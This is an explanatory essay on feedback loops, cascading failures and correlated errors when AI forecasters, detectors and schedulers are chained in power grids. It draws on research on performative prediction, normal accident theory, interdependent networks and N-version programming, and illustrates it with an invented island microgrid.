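Feedback through prices takes minutes, but feedback through retraining, in which the island's forecaster learns from demand that the scheduler held back, can take months. Researchers call a model performative when deploying it changes the data it later receives. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, traces the idea to 1928 work on economic forecasting, but its modern form dates from 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges. A model is performatively stable when retraining it on the data its deployment produces no longer changes it.

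Suppose customers want 9 megawatts on a hot afternoon, and the scheduler holds back half a megawatt for every megawatt by which the forecast exceeds 5. When the forecast is 9, the scheduler holds back 2 and the meters record 7. The engineers retrain the forecasting model on that reading, so the next forecast is 7, the scheduler holds back 1, and the meters record 8. Further rounds give readings of 7.5 and 7.75, and the forecast settles at about 7.67. The loop gain is −0.5 per retraining.

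Perdomo's condition extends this to models with many adjustable values, and it uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model's values.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (the training penalty for wrong predictions) changes when the data or the model change.
- Strong convexity, α, is the least curvature the loss has around its minimum. A sharply curved loss holds the best model firmly in place, and a flat one lets it drift.

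Changing the model by one unit moves the data by up to ε. This changes the slope of the loss by up to βε, which moves the minimum by up to βε/α. Retraining converges if βε/α is below one. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this condition in the equivalent form ε < α/β. For the island's forecaster, which is trained on squared error, β and α are both 2, so βε/α equals the sensitivity ε, which is 0.5.

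*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes updating a model's parameters from deploying the updated model. Only deployment changes the data. If the engineers retrain every week but deploy a new version twice a year, the feedback loop runs twice a year. A growing error would then take years to show, and by then the island would probably have new chargers and new customers.

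#### Strong feedback

Hardt's paper deals with feedback too strong to meet the 2020 condition. It assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable part, which the model doesn't influence, and the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient. Retraining with an added penalty on large predictions then converges exactly when the coefficient's absolute value is less than one plus the penalty. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge for any fixed coefficient. Developers normally use such penalties for a different purpose, to stop a model from fitting noise.

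Suppose the island's scheduler holds back 1.2 megawatts per megawatt of forecast above 5, instead of 0.5. A forecast of 9 now leads to a reading of 4.2. The next forecast is therefore 4.2, which is too low for the scheduler to hold anything back, so customers take the full 9 and the forecast returns to 9. Without a penalty, retraining would alternate between 9 and 4.2 indefinitely, and every second version would leave the island almost 5 megawatts short.

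A penalty of 0.5 stops the alternation, and the forecast settles at about 5.6 megawatts. But the meters then record 8.3, so the forecast is stable but 2.8 megawatts too low every hot afternoon. According to Hardt, retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute values. A ranking may be enough for a video platform deciding which clip to show first, but a scheduler needs an accurate figure in megawatts.

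Hardt also gives a simple formula that converts the penalised forecast into the one that would match the meters, here about 6.8 megawatts, if the feedback coefficient is known. Three successive models are enough to estimate the coefficient. In the gentler example, without a penalty, the forecasts were 9, 7 and 8 megawatts. Dividing the second change, +1, by the first, −2, gives −0.5, the true coefficient. Hardt shows that the method fails if the surroundings change at the same time. If new chargers had added half a megawatt before the last reading, the last forecast would have been 8.5 and the estimate −0.75. These results are proved for an idealised model with unlimited data, so it is unclear how well the method would work with three noisy versions of a real forecaster.

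The coefficient can also vary from case to case, and a guarantee then requires a penalty large enough for the largest coefficient. For example, a forecaster could be stable in mild weather but unstable on hot afternoons, when the scheduler intervenes most and the grid has the least spare capacity.

#### Several models at once

The 2026 framework for several performative models gives conditions under which joint retraining leads to a single stable set of models. With only one model, these conditions reduce to Perdomo's. Testing each model alone is not enough. For example, two forecasters might cover the north and south of the island. Each carries 0.5 of its own error into its next version and, through the shared scheduler, 0.6 of the other's. Tested alone, each has a gain of 0.5 and looks safe. If both start 0.2 megawatts too high, each is 0.22 megawatts too high after one round, because 0.5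 and 0.6 add up to a gain of 1.1. If one starts 0.2 megawatts too high and the other 0.2 too low, the gain is −0.1, so the errors shrink to 0.02 megawatts and switch signs. The outcome depends on whether the forecasters tend to err in the same direction, as they would in a heatwave.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) widens the range of training methods known to converge. It shows that an algorithm that keeps updating as data arrive will converge to performative stability if its regret, the total loss beyond that of the best single model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many standard algorithms have this property.

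The operator's error margins also depend on the feedback loop. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a method that puts a range around each forecast and guarantees how often the true value falls inside. The same number determines whether retraining converges and whether that guarantee is achievable. An operator who uses these ranges to decide how much reserve to hold could therefore lose the guarantee under the same conditions that make the forecasts unstable.

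### Accurate forecasts and unmet demand

In the gentler retraining example, the forecast settled at 7.67 megawatts and matched the metered demand, so the forecaster is perfect by the usual measure. Customers still want 9 megawatts, but the data don't record the 1.33 megawatts they want and don't get. If the island's planners used those forecasts to decide how many generators to buy, they would buy too few, and the shortage would tend to make the scheduler hold back more demand.

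A stable model can perform poorly even when its loss measures the right thing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models with those that minimise performative risk, the loss a model incurs on the data its own deployment produces. The two can differ widely. Retraining finds the best model for the current data, without accounting for how a different forecast might have made demand easier to predict. For example, if high forecasts lead the scheduler to switch chargers on and off all evening, demand becomes erratic. A lower forecast might give steadier demand and smaller errors overall, but no round of retraining would find it.

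*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes on average in every group of cases that an auditor might examine, even when the model has the highest performative risk of any. Comparing forecasts with meter readings, which is how most utilities would judge a forecaster, cannot rule this out. Miller and colleagues give conditions under which developers can minimise performative risk directly, but their method involves learning how the data change with the model in use. On a working grid, that means deliberately deploying forecasting models that may be worse than the current one.

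### Physical limits and unknown gains

On a real grid, limits eventually stop an error from growing. If the island has only 1.5 megawatts of flexible load, the scheduler cannot shift more than that, whatever the forecast. With the faulty forecaster and its gain of 1.1, a single 0.2-megawatt error would grow for 23 cycles and then stay at 1.65 megawatts. The equations therefore overstate the error's eventual size, but the growth could still exhaust the island's reserve. If the island keeps 1 megawatt in reserve, an error on the low side would use it all up after 17 cycles. Limits can also turn growth into a lasting oscillation, as with the forecasts that alternated between 9 and 4.2. Some limits cause damage themselves. For example, a relay that opens an overloaded feeder stops the growth by disconnecting a district. Engineers can choose gentler limits in advance as a safeguard.

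A more serious difficulty is that a learned model has no single gain. The island's forecaster might pass on 0.6 of a small load shift on a mild evening and 1.1 of a large one on a hot evening unlike any in its training data. The loop would appear stable in tests that used small errors and ordinary weather. Control theorists have partly addressed this problem. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) generalised the small-gain theorem for nonlinear systems and explicitly accounted for their starting conditions. Hilborne and Lanzon (2022) derived a version that holds only for inputs below a certain size, and calculated that limit for a single differential equation with a squared term, a much easier case than a forecaster with millions of adjustable values.

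A loop can be unstable even if its gain is safe at every operating point tested. Mark Aizerman proposed a similar test in 1949, when he conjectured that a loop with one nonlinear part is stable if it would be stable with every constant gain in that part's range. Counterexamples later showed that such a loop can pass this test and still oscillate persistently.

Measuring the gain at separate points in time can also make a loop look worse than it is. If the gain is 1.1 for two cycles and 0.6 for the next, the error shrinks to 73 per cent of its original size over the three cycles. An error builds only if the gain stays above one for a sustained period, so a brief rise does little harm.

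Worst-case bounds also cover the conditions between those measured, but they tend to be too large. Suppose the scheduler's gain never exceeds 1.2, the devices' 1.4 and the forecaster's 0.9. The product of these bounds is 1.51, which is above 1, so the small-gain theorem does not guarantee stability, even if the three maxima never occur under the same conditions. The problem is worse for neural networks. A simple way to bound a network's gain is to multiply the bounds of its layers. Ten layers with a bound of 1.5 each give about 58, though the network may never amplify a realistic input by more than a factor of 2.

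Part of this caution is unavoidable. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows that, for systems in which the influence of old inputs fades, a modified small-gain condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability against certain classes of unknown disturbance inside the loop. If an engineer knows only the bound on a component's gain, then some component within that bound could destabilise the loop. A less cautious verdict would require knowing more about the component, such as which inputs can occur together or how it responds under stress, and this is the information most likely to be missing for an opaque model.

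## Theory of tight coupling and shared weaknesses

Engineers can rarely measure the gain of every component in a loop, so some theories of accidents start from the structure of the whole system. The best known is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them, because small failures combine in ways nobody planned for. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is arranged, though they may be rare.

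### Complexity, coupling and safety devices

The theory rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in unexpected sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It grows when one part serves several functions, when there are many feedback loops, and when people know the process only through indirect readings. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, also includes a fixed order of steps, so the only slack is what the designers built in. Power grids were Perrow's prime example of tight coupling, according to *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025). A university, by contrast, is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling problem can usually wait a few days.

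A system that is both complex and tightly coupled requires contradictory kinds of control. Complexity requires decentralised control, because whoever is closest to a strange combination of failures must be free to act on it, but tight coupling requires rigid central control, because there is no time for discussion.

Perrow also held that added safety devices can create new ways to fail. Each device has its own connections and faults, so it adds to the complexity that causes the accidents. Suppose the engineers on the invented island install three detectors on one feeder to avoid missing faults, and let any one of them open the breaker. If each detector opens it by mistake once a year, the district loses power three times a year instead of once. Whether the extra detectors are worth having depends on how many real faults they catch that a single detector would miss.

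Normal accident theory cannot settle that kind of question because neither complexity nor coupling has a unit of measurement. It is also easy to describe a system as complex and tightly coupled after it has failed.

### The high-reliability reply

Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", which ran complex, tightly coupled operations reliably, accepted much of Perrow's description but not his pessimism. These organisations let people on the spot recognise and respond to hazards, while the centre kept an overview and coordinated the response. They trained staff for a wide range of events, and in a crisis people combined fragments of old routines with new actions. If this account is right, an organisation can have local and central control at the same time, which resolves Perrow's contradiction.

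The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. Perrow never claimed that accidents would be frequent, so one side can attribute ten years without a disaster to good management while the other attributes them to luck.

The optimistic argument depends on skilled people, and this is the more important point for AI components. Gazos and colleagues observe that a trained controller cannot produce a truly novel action and hands over control only in ways its designers specified. They are describing narrow models, each trained for a specific task. Agents built on language models are more flexible, but that also makes their actions harder to predict. In either case, the people who design and retrain the models have to exercise much of the care that a high-reliability organisation expects of its operators.

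### Organisational theory applied to a microgrid

Gazos and colleagues, a group of three sociologists and two computer scientists from Karlsruhe and Bamberg, used these theories to examine proposals for AI in microgrids. They read peer-reviewed work from 2015 to July 2022 on three functions: forecasting, fault detection and energy management. They ran no simulations or experiments. For each function, they asked how AI would change five features of the system:

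- whether its behaviour is linear or complex
- whether its coupling is tight or loose
- whether control is central or decentralised
- how much its operating conditions and its layout change
- how well its controllers can adapt

Several other functions depend on the short-term demand forecast, so its failure could disturb all of them and set off a cascade. A neural network also cannot reliably estimate the uncertainty of its output, so when conditions drift away from its training data, the output alone doesn't show that the network needs retraining.

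Fault detection involves a trade-off between detail and speed. A large central model could recognise more kinds of fault, but it takes longer to respond, and a microgrid has little inertia to slow a disturbance down. Designers would have to add simple, fast detectors around the grid to make up for the delay. These would increase the number of devices and interactions, much as Perrow's argument predicts. The central model also needs retraining whenever someone adds or removes a generator, and each retraining could introduce an error.

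The difficulty in energy management is deciding where to put control. If a single central controller fails, the whole microgrid can fail too. Local controllers avoid that, but they have to stay synchronised, so the communication network becomes critical instead.

Each of the three uses of AI tends to loosen the coupling on its own. A good forecast gives people time to prepare, a good detector isolates a fault before it spreads, and a good energy manager can drop the least important load first. But Gazos and colleagues found that the proposals did not consider what would happen if all three functions used AI at once. They expect the combined layers to increase complexity and tighten the coupling. On the island, for example, a forecast for the next hour gives an operator an hour to think. But if a scheduler commits generators and chargers to that forecast within seconds, the system has acted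 before the operator looks at the screen. Gazos and colleagues add that dangerous states could build up through unforeseen feedback loops even if every module worked reliably.

Their design principles follow from this diagnosis. Designers should map the dependencies between AI modules and keep monitoring them, balance central control against fast local control, and provide substitutes, such as a conventionally programmed controller that can take over. The system should be able to stop safely so that people can examine it, and whoever retrains a model should check whether the system's goals have changed. Before any of this, designers should ask whether AI is expected to improve any of the five features. If it isn't, they should state the real reason for using it, such as lower cost.

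These are reasoned expectations, and the study did not test whether a microgrid designed this way fails less often. Some of the principles also conflict. Unlike mapping the dependencies, adding a substitute controller has a drawback, because the controller is itself another safety device and something has to decide when to switch to it.

### The average number of further failures

A theory without units cannot tell an operator how close a system is to a large cascade. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, proposed a measure for power grids, based on the mathematics of family trees. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, L on average, and each of those can cause more. One initial failure therefore leads to L failures in the next stage, L² in the stage after that, and so on. If L is below one,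 the average total is

1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1/(1 − L).

That gives 2 failures at L = 0.5 and 10 at L = 0.9. With several initial failures, the average total is their number divided by 1 − L. The formula is the same as the one for a steady error in a stable feedback loop, but here it counts failed components, and the size of individual cascades varies widely around the average.

Dobson and colleagues assume that each failure has a small chance of disabling each of many other components, so the number of failures it directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean L. At L = 0.5, about 61 per cent of cascades end with the initial failure, and the total number of failures has a standard deviation of 2. At L = 0.9, 41 per cent end with the initial failure, but the standard deviation is 30, three times the average. An operator could see many small disturbances end quickly and conclude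 that the system is safe, even though a few very large cascades account for most of the average.

At L = 1, the probability of a cascade falls only as the 1.5th power of its size, so a cascade of 100 failures is about 32 times as rare as one of 10. Risk here means probability multiplied by damage. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the larger cascade still carries about a third as much risk as the smaller one. If damage grows faster than the 1.5th power of size, the larger cascade carries more risk. Dobson and colleagues point out that 15 years of North American blackout records also show far more large events than an exponential decline would produce.

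L depends on how heavily the system is loaded. It is below one when the load is very light, because the other lines have plenty of room if one fails, and above one when every line is at its limit, because any failure then overloads several more. Dobson and colleagues therefore suggest operating the grid so that L stays under a chosen ceiling below one. This limits how much power the grid can carry, but nobody has to foresee each sequence of failures. Engineers can list the likely sequences and guard against them, but in a large network the rare ones are too numerous to list.

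Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, tested the model on about nine years of records from a grid with roughly 200 high-voltage lines. They grouped successive outages into one cascade if they were no more than an hour apart, and started a new stage after any gap longer than a minute. This sorted 396 outages into 226 cascades. Of the outages, 296 were initial and 100 came later, so each outage led to about 0.25 more on average. At least 181 of the cascades ended in the first stage. The model's predicted distribution of cascade sizes was statistically consistent with the records.

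Ren and Dobson's test leaves out about 260 outages from two days of flashovers (electric arcs across insulation) because the records did not give their times. Those two days produced about two-thirds as many outages as the rest of the nine years. The method groups outages only by timing, and Ren and Dobson do not claim that one outage in a cascade physically caused the next.

Applying the model to AI components would require a log of which errors followed which, and infrastructure companies have no established channel for reporting such errors. The Poisson assumption would also be doubtful. It suits a grid with hundreds of lines, where losing one line slightly affects each of the others, better than an island where one forecaster feeds one scheduler. The loop gain is a more natural measure for the island.

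### Two networks that depend on each other

A cascade can also cross from one infrastructure to another, as Dobson notes in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*. The two may depend on each other, as when computers control a power grid and also need electricity from it. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) worked out the effects of mutual dependence in an idealised case.

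The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. The nodes in one could stand for power stations, and those in the other for control computers. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. It works only while its partner works and it stays connected to the largest surviving group in its own network. Removing some nodes at random disables their partners and cuts off other nodes, whose partners then fail too, and the failures can continue back and forth between the networks.

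Suppose each node has four links on average, placed at random, and 45 per cent of the nodes in one network fail. If that network stood alone, some surviving nodes would lose their connections, leaving 46 per cent of all nodes working. With a partner network, the working share in the equations falls to 46 per cent in the first network, then to 35 in the second, 28 in the first, 21 in the second and 11 in the first, after which nothing connected is left.

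Such a network could lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before falling apart if it stood alone, but the coupled pair can lose only about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses abruptly, from about 31 per cent of nodes working just short of the threshold to practically none just past it. Highly connected hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they are much less useful in a pair, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it.

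Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, objected that this account omits the physics of a grid, where rerouted power can make the next line fail hundreds of miles away. A power station keeps running without supervision when its control computer fails, and most control equipment has batteries in case the grid fails. Above all, engineers connect the power and communication networks so that a control centre can stop a cascade.

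To find out how much this matters, Korkali and colleagues simulated a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, attached to a communication network of similar layout. A control centre took readings once per simulated minute and cut demand and generation to relieve overloaded lines. They ran 1,000 random disturbances at each level of coupling, which is the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network. In the comparison below, 5 per cent of nodes failed at the start.

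| Model | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication survives any loss of power | Fewer large collapses |
| Intermediate | The more local demand goes unserved, the likelier the communication node is to fail | Fewer large collapses, with a smaller benefit |
| Vulnerable | A communication failure also shuts down local generation and demand | More large collapses |
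| Buldyrev and colleagues' model | Every failure crosses at once | More large collapses |

Korkali and colleagues regard the "vulnerable" version as unrealistic, since engineers design grids to avoid that dependence. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), makes the same distinction, saying that coupling a grid to its control network helps if a power station keeps running when its control node fails, and harms if it doesn't. Results for other kinds of coupling differ. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models networks that can pass excess load to each other, as neighbouring grids do. In one case, adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade in a network by 70 per cent, but adding too many let failures spread in from the neighbouring network.

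These results rule out a general claim that connecting more components makes a grid more fragile. They are less reassuring about AI, because a failed controller in Korkali's simulations stops communicating or, at worst, shuts down its own site. It never stays online and issues wrong instructions, as a scheduler with a bad forecast would. The control centre also calculates the best available response from correct readings.

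### Failures with a shared cause

The network models assume that initial failures are random, but real failures often occur together. In Ren and Dobson's records, the distribution of the number of initial outages had an unexpected peak at six, partly because some cascades began with a fault on a busbar, the conductor where several lines meet, and relays tripped every connected line at once. When L is 0.25, six initial outages lead to eight outages in total on average, compared with 1.3 for a single initial outage. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) presents a method for estimating cascade risk when initial outages are correlated in this way.

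Shared causes matter most where engineers rely on several components to back each other up. Suppose each of the island's three detectors misses 1 per cent of faults. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each detector's misses have a cause that affects all three. That cause alone makes all three miss 0.1 × 0.01 of faults, or one in a thousand. The remaining misses coincide with probability 0.009³, or less than one in a million, which hardly changes the result.

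| Detectors | All miss, no shared cause | All miss, 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

With 50 faults a year, the independent detectors would all miss the same fault about once every 20,000 years, and those with a shared weakness about once every 20 years. The second detector is still worth buying, but the third adds almost no protection and as many false trips as the second. Reducing the shared part from 10 per cent of misses to 1 per cent would help far more than adding a fourth detector, because all the detectors would then miss only about one fault in 10,000.

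The 10 per cent is an assumption, and only measurements on real models can replace it. There are plenty of reasons to expect some overlap, because AI components in the same grid may share a good deal:

- Sensors: a very large fault current can distort the output of the current transformer that all three detectors read.
- Weather feeds: if one weather service misses a cold, still evening, the demand forecast will be too low and the wind forecast too high at the same time.
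- Training data: models trained on records without a single ice storm will all meet their first one unprepared.
- Vendors: a faulty update can reach every product from the same supplier overnight.
- Base models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular jobs: a blind spot in one can survive in every version adapted from it, even if different companies did the adapting.

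Buying from different suppliers reduces the overlap only if the suppliers differ in these respects. Two companies may train on the same public records or subscribe to the same weather service without the buyer knowing.

Testing each detector on its own would not reveal a shared cause, because each one misses 1 per cent of faults either way. The engineers would have to run all three on the same faults and count how often they miss together. The island's history is too short for this test. In ten years it has about 500 faults, and each detector misses about five of them. Even if 10 per cent of the misses are shared, there is a 61 per cent chance that the ten-year record contains no fault that all three missed.

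## Laboratory experiments on chained models

One small island has too few faults in ten years to show whether its detectors share a weakness, but a laboratory can run the same software on a million test cases. It can also change one component while keeping the rest fixed, which is seldom possible on a working grid. The experiments so far have been in image recognition, ordinary programming and language models, and none involved a power system.

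### What Google's engineers reported

Several of the experiments follow up *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described entanglement, summarised as "changing anything changes everything". They argued from practice and reported no measurements. Engineers can swap a conventional program module for another that meets the same specification. They use machine learning specifically when they cannot write the desired behaviour down, so nobody has a list of the features of a model's output that other models have come to depend on.

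One form of entanglement is the correction cascade. An engineer who needs to adapt a model to a slightly different problem may train a small second model to correct the first, and later a third to correct the second. Suppose the island's demand forecast is 0.5 megawatts too high on public holidays, and a correction model has learned to subtract 0.5 on those days. If the forecaster's team then fixes the holiday error, the corrected forecast becomes 0.5 megawatts too low. With several corrections in a row, improving any single model may make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. ERCOT's idea of training a model to correct its existing inertia calculation would be a one-step correction of this kind.

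An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Forecasts often go into a shared log, where an engineer in a hurry may read them. If the island's water company planned its pumping from the logged demand forecast, a new forecasting model would change when the pumps run, and the pumps would change the demand that the model learns from. The forecasting team's diagrams would not include this loop. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access and using frozen copies of an output until engineers have checked the new version. Frozen copies become outdated, though, and need maintenance.

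### Simulated repairs to a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured entanglement in a system that captioned photographs using three trained models in sequence. A visual detector listed words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it recognised in the image. A language model turned those words into 500 candidate captions without access to the image. A reranker then compared the candidates with the image and picked one.

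Improving each model would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to simulate the improvements. For 1,000 images, workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each corrected output back into the system, ran the later models unchanged, and had workers rate the final captions. The corrections and ratings cost $1,850 in total.

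| Simulated repair | Captions rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the verbs in the detector's output, which describe activities, made the system slightly worse. The net loss was seven captions in 1,000, which could be chance. But in the separate ratings, accuracy hardly changed, while the language score fell from 4.51 to 4.43 out of five and more captions failed to make sense. This suggests that the loss came from the language model, which had learned which combinations of words are common and handled correct but unusual lists badly, producing captions such as "a woman holding an office".

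The system failed in a similar way on a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector had listed a computer that wasn't in the photograph. When the workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the designers had expected to help most. Only about 81 per cent of the images had a satisfactory caption among the top ten candidates, which limited what the reranker could do alone. Repairing all three models exceeded that limit because it gave the reranker better candidates.

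The captioning system is long obsolete, so its percentages are only of historical interest. Nushi and colleagues also didn't try the obvious remedy of retraining the later models on the corrected input. Retraining might have removed the losses, as it would in the holiday example.

### Better input, worse results after retraining

Retraining the downstream model does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call an improvement to a model self-defeating if it lowers that model's test error but raises the error of a downstream model, even after engineers have retrained the downstream model on the new input.

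To explain how this can happen, they start from the lowest error that any system could reach on the downstream task, and divide whatever lies above it into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

- Upstream error would remain even with the best conceivable downstream model, because the upstream output lacks something the task needs.
- Approximation error is the further loss from using a limited type of downstream model. For example, a better upstream model may place points closer to their true positions in such a way that a straight line no longer separates the two classes. A downstream model that can only draw straight lines then does worse.
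- Estimation error is the loss from training that downstream model on too little data. Better input may call for a more complicated rule, and the examples that were enough to learn the old rule may be too few for the new one.

An improvement is self-defeating when it raises the sum. On the island, this would most easily happen through the upstream error. Suppose the old forecaster is off by 0.2 megawatts for 22 hours of the day and by 0.3 during the two-hour evening peak, while a new one is off by 0.15 outside the peak and 0.5 during it. The new forecaster's average error is lower, at about 0.18 megawatts against 0.21, so it looks better in the usual comparison. But its forecast is much worse at the peak, when the scheduler has the least room for error, and retraining the scheduler cannot supply information that the forecast lacks.

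When a downstream model has two sources, part of the upstream error depends on how their outputs combine. If two forecasts are off by 0.3 megawatts in opposite directions, their average is exactly right. If a new version of one is off by only 0.2 megawatts, but in the same direction as the other, the average is off by 0.25. Sculley and colleagues had warned of this effect in combined models, and it applies to any operator that averages forecasts, as ERCOT does. Wu and colleagues add that retraining cannot help if the improved model makes exactly the same predictions as the other source, because the downstream model then loses whatever the old version contributed.

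#### The vehicle-detection case

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can convert disparity into distance. Two other models use these distances to find cars and pedestrians.

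Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same small disparity error distorts the distance about four times as much at 40 metres as at 20. The original model's training penalised errors in distance, which gave distant points more weight. The new model's training penalised errors in disparity, which the researchers also used to score both models. The new model had a lower average error overall (1.21 against 1.28) and within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32), but a higher one beyond 20 metres (1.20 against about 1.1).

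The researchers then retrained detectors of two designs on each model's output. The scores are average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms; 100 is perfect.

| Task | Detector design | With original disparity model | With improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
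| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| The same, trained on nearby pedestrians only | Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| The same, trained on nearby pedestrians only | Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Car detection got worse with both designs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, because most cars are fairly far away, where the improved model is less accurate. But the drops are only about one point, and each combination has only one score, so luck in training is hard to rule out.

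With the improved model, one detector design lost almost seven points on pedestrians, even though the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the improved model is better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the improved model gave better results with both designs, although Point-RCNN's score only returned to roughly where it had started.

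A large enough improvement did help, as Point-RCNN's score for cars rose to 68 with perfect disparity maps. The risk therefore comes from partial improvements that move errors elsewhere, and most updates to a forecasting model are of that kind.

These detectors are also dated, but a newer system has shown a related problem. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one configuration, a single round accepted seven changes, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the detector's bias, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. Ten further rounds did not recover the loss. An operator who approves updates to several models one by one and installs them on the same night would take a similar risk.

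### Separate programs, shared mistakes

The calculation for the island's three detectors assumed that 10 per cent of each one's misses had a shared cause. Experiments on redundant software can at least show whether such overlap is common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

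In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the entry test wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases.

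Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so 1,255 times, and on two of those occasions eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem and did not claim that voting is useless.

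#### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and asked for each program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against about 115 expected. Many had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using another supplier's agent or another programming language often did not prevent this mistake.

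Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The groups that did fail did so on about 416 cases on average, because voting removed mistakes found in only one program but had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared.

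*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that supports the same conclusion. The test used twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

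#### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Most infrastructure companies that use language models will ask them questions rather than have them write redundant programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

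| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than expected. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because almost anyone would find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

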